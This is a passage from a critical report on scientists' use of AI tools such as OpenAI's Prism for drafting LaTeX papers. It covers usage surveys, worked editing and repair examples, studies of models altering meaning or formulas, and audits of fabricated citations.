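By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, and OpenAI had raised its goal to 200,000. It planned to start awarding 50,000 new places on November 23 to the first eligible applicants. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026) reported that each could bring two collaborators, for up to 150,000 people in all, and that this round offered the ChatGPT Plus plan.

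### The November study of 1,819 scientists

The programme also gave OpenAI a group of users it knew were academics, and studying them avoids the biggest weakness of the January report. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji works at OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao is a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a paid OpenAI contractor.

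The study has two parts. In the first, automated classifiers labeled the research activity in each of 580,186 messages sent between August 20 and September 22. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers saw only the labels. In the second, 251 participants answered a survey. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives many of the details and interprets them more carefully than most of the coverage.

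These scientists are unusually heavy users. They sent an average of 319 scientific messages each in less than five weeks, or about 66 a week, which is ten times the rate of advanced messages per user in the January report. The definitions differ, and the participants had free access to better models, but the gap is so large that they probably aren't typical. They had all applied for more access to ChatGPT, and those in the survey had also volunteered to answer questions about AI.

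OpenAI put two percentages at the top of its web summary, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*. One is that 98% of the surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The survey asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to estimate how long it would take with AI. Of the 250 who answered, 244 expected it sooner. The percentages in EconoTimes make it possible to work out how much sooner:

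| Expected gain on a ten-year discovery | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten years | 54 | 21.6% |
| At least three years, but less than seven | 126 | 50.4% |
| Some gain, but less than three years | 64 | 25.6% |
| No gain | 6 | 2.4% |

So the 98% includes both people who expect a ten-year discovery to take three years and people who expect it to take nine. The table is more informative than the headline because it shows that 72% expected to save at least three years, which would be a big change. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic. According to 智东西, 31% of them thought the discovery would take less than three years with AI, compared with 10% of engineers. Engineers were presumably less optimistic because they have to build and test things. All of these figures are forecasts by enthusiasts about a hypothetical discovery.

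The other headline finding is that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This is better evidence than a forecast because the researchers counted what people did. But they included any scientist who sent at least three messages about ideas during the whole period, when the average participant sent over 300 messages.

Scientists brought a specific question and wanted help with it in about 35% of the messages about ideas, and asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in 36%. They asked it to propose what to study in only 23%. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), citing *Nature*'s coverage, reports that Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that using ChatGPT for ideas could draw research towards the same popular topics. Liao himself said it was an open question how many of the AI's ideas ended up in finished papers.

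### How much time it saves

Survey participants also estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research activity. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35.

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. A 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR supports his doubt. Experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust any figure based on people's impressions.

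Google's own survey of over 600 scientists reported a more modest-sounding saving of nearly seven hours a week (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). The two results can be reconciled. If AI-assisted work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, each hour of it saves 0.9 hours, so a scientist would need just under eight such hours a week to save seven. That would mean AI nearly doubles a scientist's speed for about one working day in five. This is a rough calculation across two different groups of people, but its result seems far more plausible than scientists doing everything twice as fast.

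Scientists spend some of the time they save checking AI output. In OpenAI's survey, the most common difficulty, named by 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct ChatGPT's output. Google's respondents reported strong demand for ways to verify output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. All three companies were studying a use of AI that they hope to sell. An independent trial that measured the time to a finished, correct paper would be more useful than another survey.

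### Reading and writing come first

The November study supports the January report on what scientists use ChatGPT for. Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication made up 26.9%. Liao and colleagues calculated each person's shares before averaging them, so a few people who send thousands of messages about code count no more than anyone else. Requests for ChatGPT to carry out a whole research project on its own made up 0.4%.

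This is decent evidence that academics who like ChatGPT use it to read the literature and write about it, the two activities Prism brought together. More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to evaluate manuscripts, which should worry journals, since many restrict or forbid this in peer review. Nobody read the messages, so nobody checked by hand whether the classifiers had categorized them correctly.

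Liao and colleagues also measured how often a scientist's next scientific message in the same conversation, within seven days, asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise what it had produced. For the average scientist, this happened after 31.8% of requests. The rate was highest for writing and communication requests, at 38%. People revise good paragraphs too, so a follow-up doesn't necessarily mean the first answer was bad. The measure also excludes corrections scientists made themselves after pasting the text into their papers, so the true amount of rewriting is probably higher.

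## Drafting and revising a paper with the model inside the document

Scientists in OpenAI's November study returned to ChatGPT for corrections more often after writing requests than after any other kind of request. To make such corrections in Prism, the author repeatedly asks for a change, reads the proposed LaTeX, keeps or undoes it, and compiles again.

### Importing a paper and asking for changes

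Many authors will start with a paper they began elsewhere. According to OpenAI's help page, they can import a folder or ZIP file through Prism's Import menu or by dragging it into the project list. Overleaf users first download their project as a ZIP. Prism unpacks it and opens all the files together, including the text, the BibTeX file and the images.

The first compile often goes wrong. When HKUST Library imported an Overleaf project in February 2026, figures were missing from the PDF, and clicking "Fix with AI" restored them within seconds. Ian Mulvany's old master's thesis on supernovae had missing files and produced errors, but he got it to compile with the model's help.

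Figures often fail to load because of a wrong file path. LaTeX normally looks for images starting from the main document's folder, but OpenAI tells Prism users whose figures won't load to write the path relative to the source file that loads the image. A chapter in a subfolder then needs `../` before the name of an image in the main folder, even if the paper compiled elsewhere without it. A model can also clear a missing-image error by deleting the command that loads the image, which lets the paper compile without the figure, so the author should count the figures after any automatic repair.

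Once the project opens, the author can ask for a change, such as a new four-by-four table. It is best to read the proposed LaTeX before clicking Keep, while the old and new versions are both on the screen.

If the paper fails to compile, OpenAI advises starting with the first error in the log. Red and yellow markers in the margin show where Prism detected problems, and the author can ask the model to explain and fix a particular one. If the fix doesn't work, the author can undo the latest change or put a percent sign in front of suspect lines so that LaTeX skips them. OpenAI also recommends making small edits and compiling often. This is good advice with or without AI, because if compiling fails after one small edit, that edit is probably the cause.

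On March 4, 2026, OpenAI automated part of this cycle. Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* (2026) reported that the company had built Codex into Prism and replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3. Prism could now run code, compile a paper, inspect the output and revise it in a loop. The loop should catch most broken commands, but it helps much less with wrong numbers.

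Prism also offers Skills, which are saved sets of instructions for particular tasks. OpenAI's example is Paper Review, which gives editorial and factual feedback. An author could run it on a finished draft and decide which comments to act on. This takes longer than letting the model rewrite the draft, but the author keeps control of the wording.

### A missing \end command, from error to repair

Suppose an author has accidentally deleted one line from this short paper:

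```latex
\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
Table~\ref{tab:eff} gives the efficiency of the detector.
\begin{table}
  \centering
  \caption{Detector efficiency by run.}
  \label{tab:eff}
  \begin{tabular}{lrr}
    Run & Events & Efficiency \\
    A   & 1204   & 0.91 \\
    B   & 1187   & 0.88
  \end{tabular}

The efficiency fell by 0.03 between the two runs.
\end{document}
```

The inner block, `tabular`, holds the rows and columns. The outer block, `table`, adds the caption and number, and lets LaTeX move the whole thing to a convenient place on the page. The inner block has its closing command, but the outer one doesn't. The log contains these two errors, among others:

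```text
! LaTeX Error: \begin{table} on input line 4 ended by \end{document}.
! You can't use `\end' in internal vertical mode.
```

The first message identifies the fault and the line where the table starts. The second is about the `\end{document}` line, which contains no error, so an author who started there would look in the wrong place.

A good request would be: "The table on line 4 has no \end{table}. Add it directly after \end{tabular} and change nothing else." The end of the file should then look like this:

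```latex
    B   & 1187   & 0.88
  \end{tabular}
\end{table}

The efficiency fell by 0.03 between the two runs.
\end{document}
```

The request specifies where to put the missing command because the document would also compile with it just before `\end{document}`. The last sentence would then become part of the table, so LaTeX would centre it under the bottom row and move the two together.

The author checks the repair in the PDF. The last sentence should be in the body of the paper, the six cells of data should be unchanged, and the opening sentence should refer to Table 1 instead of showing "??".

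### Renaming a symbol across the project

The missing command affected one spot in one file. A change of notation can affect every file in the project, and then it helps a lot that the model can read them all. Here are four lines from a physics paper that uses the letter σ (sigma) for two different things:

```latex
% methods.tex
Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured energies.

% results.tex
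\[ \Delta E = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \]
At this energy the cross-section is $\sigma_0 = 4.1$ barns.

% figures.tex
\caption{Energy spectrum. The band extends $2\sigma$ either side of the mean.}
```

A referee finds it confusing that a paper uses σ for the standard deviation and σ₀ for the cross-section, and asks the author to write the standard deviation as *s*. A chatbot that sees only the equation would leave σ in the definition and the caption, and the paper would still compile. An ordinary find-and-replace would change σ in all three files, but it would also turn σ₀ into *s*₀.

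A model with access to the whole project has the information it needs to change the three standard deviations and leave the cross-section alone. Afterwards, the author can search for `\sigma` and check that every remaining one is a cross-section. If the figure has a σ on its axis, editing the LaTeX won't change it because the label is part of an image, so someone has to redraw the plot with the program that made it.

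An author who expects to rename the symbol again can define a command such as `\newcommand{\sd}{s}` at the top of the paper and type `\sd` wherever the symbol appears. Changing it then means editing only that line, which doesn't require AI.

Large edits are riskier. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields. They asked each model to make a change and then reverse it, so a perfect model would reproduce the original document. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them in date order. GPT-5.2's documents were 92.7% similar to the originals after two edits, but only 66.1% similar after twenty.

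Most of the damage came from rare, serious failures. The models made almost no mistakes in many rounds, then lost ten or more percentage points in a single round. About 16% of GPT-5.2's runs had such a failure within the first two edits, and 61% had one within twenty. So a series of clean edits is weak evidence that the next will be clean. The best models also tended to corrupt content more than delete it, which is worse for an author because a changed number is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

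GPT-5.2's final score rose from 66.1% to 74.5% when Laban and colleagues removed related files that came with the documents but weren't needed for the task. The model also found it harder to reorganise a whole document than to make local edits. Renaming a symbol should therefore be fairly safe, since it is a local edit repeated in several places, but merging two chapters is much riskier.

The test was harsher than normal use of Prism because nobody checked the edits between rounds. The models were also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after twenty edits, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. The models available in December 2026 almost certainly do better.

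### Turning photographs into LaTeX and TikZ

When Prism converts a photographed formula, the result is ordinary LaTeX mathematics. For a diagram, it is usually TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX in which a figure is a short program of points, lines and labels. This program draws a right-angled triangle and labels its corners:

```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}
  \draw (0,0) node[left] {$C$} -- (2,0) node[right] {$B$}
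    -- (0,3) node[left] {$A$} -- cycle;
\end{tikzpicture}
```

Early users had mixed results. A librarian at HKUST Library uploaded an image of several equations, and Prism converted them to LaTeX correctly, even though some vectors were in bold and others had arrows. The librarian also asked Prism to place the original image beside the result, which makes errors much easier to spot.

Two days after the launch, S. Anand gave Prism an image of part of a paper and asked for LaTeX. In *OpenAI Prism for LaTeX*, he wrote that the errors were "too many to list". He didn't describe them, so it is hard to tell whether the model misread the mathematics or only the layout. He still thought the tool was useful for people who were experimenting, but not for those about to publish.

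Seah (2026), a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes in *Goodbye to Overleaf* how she uploaded a screenshot of a three-dimensional plot of x²y/(x⁴ + y²). Prism added the missing plotting package, but the code didn't compile until she changed the colour scheme, and then only half the legend was visible.

The code Seah published contains another discrepancy, which she didn't mention. The model had added 0.000001 to the bottom of the fraction, presumably to avoid dividing by zero at the origin, while the caption still gave the original formula. The plot would look practically the same, but the original function is a standard textbook example of one that has no limit at the origin, and the extra term gives it one.

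She also asked for an illustrated proof of Pythagoras' theorem. The diagram lacked corner labels, and when she asked for them, Prism put A, B and C on every triangle. She twice asked Prism to move a single letter, but both times the code failed to compile, so she changed the coordinates by hand. Her article came out eight days after the March update, but she describes Prism as using GPT-5.2, so her tests probably predate the automatic compile loop.

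Later benchmarks suggest that much of the problem is code that doesn't compile. In *Edit2TikZ*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image of a scientific figure and an instruction to change it, and asked them to write a complete TikZ program for the new version. The programs from the eight proprietary models compiled about 75% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 88%, and GPT-5.6 Sol managed 76%.

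Zhang and colleagues also scored how well each model carried out the requested changes, giving zero to any figure that didn't compile. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 75 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64. Without the failed figures, both average about 85, so the whole gap comes from compiling. This is encouraging for a tool that can compile its output and try again. Training can also help. In *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained to reproduce figures in TikZ wrote code that compiled 97.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

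Even when the code compiles, the drawing can be wrong. In *HistGramBench*, Tran, He and colleagues (2026) asked six inexpensive models to redraw 2,507 diagrams from mathematical works printed between 1551 and 1933. They checked facts that a reader would take from each diagram, such as whether a point lies on a circle. The models reproduced between 20% and 59% of these facts. Most of the failures came from answers that produced no drawing at all. In the drawings that were produced, parallel lines and tangents were especially difficult. Adding text from the same page made no difference overall, so the surrounding context that OpenAI advertises may not help much with copying a diagram. The best models of late 2026 would surely do better, but even one line that misses its circle is an unacceptable error in a geometry paper.

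### Formulas that compile and are wrong

A formula can be almost entirely right and still useless. The first line below is the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The second is the same formula after a model has overlooked a minus sign in the photograph:

```latex
\[ p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)} \]
\[ p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)} \]
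```

Both compile and look nearly identical on the page. But with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first gives about 0.004 at *x* = 3, and the second gives about 36. The correct curve falls towards zero on both sides, while the other grows without limit.

Swapped indices are harder to find. Multiplying a matrix *A* by a vector *x* means summing *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over *j*. If the model writes *A*ⱼᵢ instead, it swaps the matrix's rows and columns. A symmetric matrix gives the same result either way, so the author needs to test the formula on one that isn't symmetric. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector (1, 0), the correct formula gives (1, 3) and the swapped one gives (1, 2).

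Average accuracy scores can hide such mistakes. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) includes a small test of handwritten formulas in which the best model's LaTeX was 83% similar to the correct code on average but matched it exactly for only 41% of the formulas. The exact-match figure slightly understates accuracy, since different code can print the same formula. Comparing the printed formulas avoids this problem, and authors can do the same by placing the photograph next to the PDF.

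Sometimes the model changes a formula that looks wrong. When HKUST Library asked Prism to convert and check handwritten chemical equations, it balanced the unbalanced ones. This was helpful because a check had been requested, but it would be a serious error in a paper that quotes someone else's faulty equation in order to criticise it. The instructions in *ParseFixer* (2026), a system for converting scanned documents, include a good safeguard: "Do not simplify, expand, solve, rewrite, translate, or interpret the formula."

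### When a grammar edit changes the meaning

Prose is harder to check than a formula, which an author can test with numbers. An edited sentence may read better than the original while making a different claim. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their first drafts after receiving comments from experts.

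The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions, ranging from completing or expanding the essay to correcting only the grammar. They measured changes in meaning with software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' own revisions had shifted the essays' meaning slightly, in various directions. The models shifted it much further and mostly in the same direction, and the shift was large even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

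One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku edited the text for grammar, it reversed the argument, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, although this no longer followed.

Some of the experts' comments were about claims and evidence, so a model that was supposed to fix only grammar also received suggestions about content. This may explain part of the shift, but it can't explain all of it, because the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more when the researchers left the comments out.

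The study's best-known result, a 68.9% rise in the share of essays that took no side, comes from a separate experiment, not from the grammar edits. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write much of their essay. The 68.9% figure compares these heavy users with the people who wrote without AI.

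Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, which would also produce more neutral essays. The light users' essays resembled those written without AI, so asking a model for advice seems much safer than asking it for text.

Essays like these are only a rough guide to scientific papers. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues say only that their findings may generalise to other kinds of writing. Researchers have data and co-authors to keep them to their conclusion, and they would probably notice if a model reversed it. Small qualifications are more at risk, because scientific claims depend heavily on phrases such as "may", "in mice" and "in this sample", and a model that deletes "perhaps" from an essay could delete these too. The experiments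 show that a model told to correct only grammar may still change the meaning, but they don't show how often this would happen in a physics paper.

Tests on scientific text have found similar problems. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists typical changes in AI rewrites, including omitted method names, removed hedges and added procedures the original never mentioned. In a small trial with invented data in *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models strengthened the claims or removed cautious wording in all 45 cases. They were asked to make a paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal", which encourages exaggeration. But the models still removed some hedges when given rules designed to prevent overclaiming.

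According to *SciZoom* (2026), the frequency of hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. AI editing is an obvious possible cause, but fashion or stricter word limits could also have contributed.

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), edits by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved weak scientific abstracts but made good ones worse. Good writers may therefore have the least to gain from a model's edits. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since abstracts with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to average when measured again, but the result is still a reason to leave a good paragraph alone.

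### A routine for accepting edits

1. **Make small requests.** Ask for one change to one paragraph or equation, and avoid words like "compelling". For style edits, add a restriction such as this one from *Style over Substance* (2026): "Do not change any factual content, claims, results, numbers, or citations." It lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

2. **Compare the versions before clicking Keep.** Read the deleted words as well as the new ones. For a longer passage, ask for the original, the revision and a reason for each change, as *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) recommends. A plausible reason doesn't make the change correct.

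3. **Compile and look at the page.** Fix the first error first. When the log is clean, check that every figure and table is still there and that no text has moved into a caption or table.

4. **Recompute every equation the edit touched.** Put in simple numbers, try an extreme case, and compare the signs and indices with the original notes.

5. **Reread the claims and hedges.** Check each number against the results, and look for any "may", "suggests" or "in this sample" that has disappeared. If the new sentence claims more than the data support, click Undo.

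## Finding literature and checking every citation

When authors added every reference themselves, they knew where each one came from. In Prism, the model can also add references, so authors have to check works that perhaps none of them has read.

### Asking Prism for related work

On its help page, OpenAI suggests asking Prism to add a bibliography, "including suggesting related work I may have missed". Prism then searches sources such as arXiv, writes a BibTeX entry for each work and places the citations. It can also revise the text to match. *New OpenAI tool renews fears that “AI slop” will overwhelm scientific research* (Edwards, 2026) describes a press demonstration in which an OpenAI employee had Prism find relevant papers, work them into a manuscript and format the bibliography.

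A librarian at HKUST Library tried this in February with Agent, a Prism feature for tasks that take several steps. Agent returned a list of papers sorted by topic and relevance, most of them preprints or open-access articles. The librarian then asked it to add links or DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) and note which papers the manuscript already cited. Agent found five that the manuscript didn't cite, all with correct links and DOIs. It proposed adding entries to `refs.bib` and citations to `paper.tex`, and waited for approval each time. The entries were accurate, but the new text in the related-work section covered all five papers in two sentences. The librarian recommended Agent for spotting missing citations, but not as the main way to search the literature.

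Seah made the same request twice on the same document, which dealt partly with Pythagoras' theorem. On that topic, the two lists of references had only Euclid's *Elements* in common. The references changed again when Prism created the BibTeX file, which left out a 1990 book by Eves that Prism had originally suggested. None of the references looked fabricated to her, though she had trouble verifying the content of two behind paywalls. An author who approves a list in the chat should also check the BibTeX file, because it may contain different works.

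### Linking a Zotero library

Prism can also connect to Zotero, the reference manager. This suits authors who have already collected their sources and only need to cite them.

The Zotero link works with a user's personal library but not with group libraries, which research teams use to share references. A team would have to copy the items into someone's personal library, or export a BibTeX file and upload it. The link can also get stuck after a user changes accounts or API keys (the codes that let one program connect to another). OpenAI's support staff then have to unlink the old connection, and they need the user's numeric Zotero ID, not the username.

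If citations appear as "[?]" although the BibTeX file is there, OpenAI suggests making sure that the main document loads it. For a file called `refs.bib`, these two lines do so:

```latex
\bibliographystyle{plain}
\bibliography{refs}
```

### How a model makes up a reference

A language model writes references as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word fragment. References follow a rigid format, and certain names, topics and journals recur within each research field. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can combine these into a plausible citation to a work that doesn't exist.

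*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session mental health interventions in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such interventions and has written papers with the other two. Volume 18 is plausible for 2022. The DOI begins like others from that journal, but it leads nowhere.

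A model can also corrupt real references by rewording titles or changing DOIs when it formats a bibliography, and some authors don't notice. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and the DOI didn't lead to his work. A co-author of the dental paper said that the authors had reviewed all of ChatGPT's suggested references, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

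A reference manager saves the record that a publisher or database supplies, with the title, authors and year in separate fields, and copies those fields into the journal's citation style rather than composing the reference itself. As Edwards points out, EndNote has formatted citations for over 30 years without inventing any. A stored record can contain a mistake, such as a wrong year, which the program then copies.

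Letting the model search the web helps it find the real paper. But if it then writes the BibTeX entry itself, it can still guess missing details.

### Four ways a citation can fail

The BibTeX example at the start of this report was a 2019 paper by Viering, Mey and Loog, who asked whether a model fitted to more data reliably gets better. A citation in a paper on that subject could fail in four ways:

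- **The work doesn't exist.** The model invents a follow-up paper by the same three people, with a plausible title and conference.
- **The details are wrong.** The 2019 paper appears with the wrong authors or year. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, one reference has a real title and the correct venue, but every author is wrong.
- **The work doesn't support the claim.** The manuscript cites the 2019 paper as proof that more data always helps, when it only posed the question.
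- **An important work is missing.** The manuscript cites the 2019 question but none of the later papers that answered it for particular cases.

A program can catch most citations of nonexistent works by looking up their titles. Catching wrong details requires comparing the citation with the correct record, and someone has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. The author or a reviewer has to know the field to notice that a work is missing.

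### How many references point to nothing

Two audits published in May 2026 covered about 2.5 million papers each and produced very different numbers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares their methods.

In their *Lancet* letter *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined open-access biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive from January 2023 to February 2026. They looked up each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, they searched for the cited title in several databases, and used AI and manual checks to remove false alarms. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

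Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Because these databases always lack some real works, they measured the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT and counted only the increase since then as fabricated. By August 2025, this increase came to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. They estimated almost 147,000 fabricated references for 2025 across the four collections.

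Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in a single month for PubMed Central alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues excluded over a fifth of references for lack of a usable identifier, and fabricated references often have a dead DOI or none. They also tested how many of their flags were right but not how many fakes they missed, as Practical Neurology noted, so their count is a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true scale, but their method can't identify individual fakes, and anything besides fabrication that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate.

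Neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference, but Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, so models are the most likely cause of most of the increase.

Smaller audits with more checking by hand also found increases. Naddaf and Quill's team at *Nature* worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The team then checked the 100 most suspicious ones itself. It found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that seemed not to exist, 22 had suspicious references that turned out to be genuine, and 13 remained unclear. The 65 publications are about 1.6% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher because nobody checked a few hundred others that the software had flagged.

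AI conferences have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated citations at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. The organisers of ACL, one of these conferences, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 meeting.

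Automatic flags alone would have exaggerated the number of invalid citations. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from AI and security conferences through their software, which flagged 2,530. After checking each flagged citation by hand, they judged only 739 to be invalid. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checking reduced 464 candidates to 30 confirmed fabrications. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.61% of papers in 2025, but the share had already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, so AI does not account for all of them.

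Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 91% of the papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. So a bibliography can contain a fake even if its first ten entries are genuine.

### Wrong details, even with search

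Early chatbots without web search invented a large share of the references they gave, but those rates are weak evidence about current tools. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search turned on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers, one at a time, and asked for the BibTeX entry.

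The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, such as a missing issue number or DOI, and only 1.8% of fields were fabricated. An author can add a missing issue number in seconds, and many readers wouldn't notice if it were left out.

The age and fame of a paper affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for famous older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although the models searched the web in nearly every case. They seem to have relied partly on memory, which works only for papers they had seen often in training. But a related-work search is most useful for recent papers, which an author is most likely to have missed.

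Correcting entries against stored records fixed many of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a small program, clibib, that fetches a paper's record through Zotero's software and uses the DOI registry Crossref as a backup. When the models used these records to revise their entries, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of fields that had been right became wrong.

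Models can fabricate links too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents that can search the web. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. In a separate test, three models used a link checker to correct their own answers, which cut their dead links to under 1%.

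OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so the error rates are probably lower now. Prism produced no fabricated references in the two librarians' trials, but those trials covered only a handful of works, far too few to detect an error rate of 1%.

### Unsupported claims and missing works

None of these audits measured how often a real source fails to support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues call this the more common problem, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the "bigger and more important problem". This is plausible, since people misrepresented sources long before AI and database lookups don't catch it, but there is no good figure for how often it happens.

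Missing works are just as hard to count. Seah's two lists barely overlapped, so neither can have been close to complete. The HKUST librarian got mostly open-access papers and preprints, which leaves a serious gap in fields whose main journals are behind paywalls.

Models' suggestions may also be biased towards famous authors. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with similar papers that had none, and found that the genuine references in the first group favoured more productive and more cited researchers. This evidence is only suggestive, because less experienced authors may cite famous people anyway. Still, an author who relies on a model's suggestions should search separately for work by lesser-known groups.

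### Who pays for the checking

At the press demonstration, someone asked Kevin Weil about fake citations. According to Edwards, he replied that "none of this absolves the scientist of the responsibility to verify" that the references are correct. He is right that authors are responsible, since they know why they are citing each work and put their names on the paper. But his answer leaves out how much work it takes to check references, and how much of that work OpenAI could have done for them.

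Checking a source the author has already read takes a minute or two. If the model has just suggested the source, the author has to find it and read at least the relevant part. At an assumed five minutes each, 40 such references would take over three hours, and a difficult paper alone can take an afternoon. Prism therefore saves time on finding sources but not on reading them, which makes it tempting to skip the reading. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted copying BibTeX entries without checking them.

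When authors don't check their references, other people have to, and they know less about why each reference is there. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to check their 2,530 flagged citations, or roughly eight per person per working day if they did nothing else. These cases were unusually difficult, but editors end up with the same kind. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. For ICLR 2026, an AI conference, GPTZero screened over 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check.

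Reviewers and moderators still miss many fabricated references. In the survey, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Readers then waste time looking for works that don't exist. arXiv now bans people for a year over fabricated references (DSHR's Blog, *Flooded Zones Part 1*, 2026).

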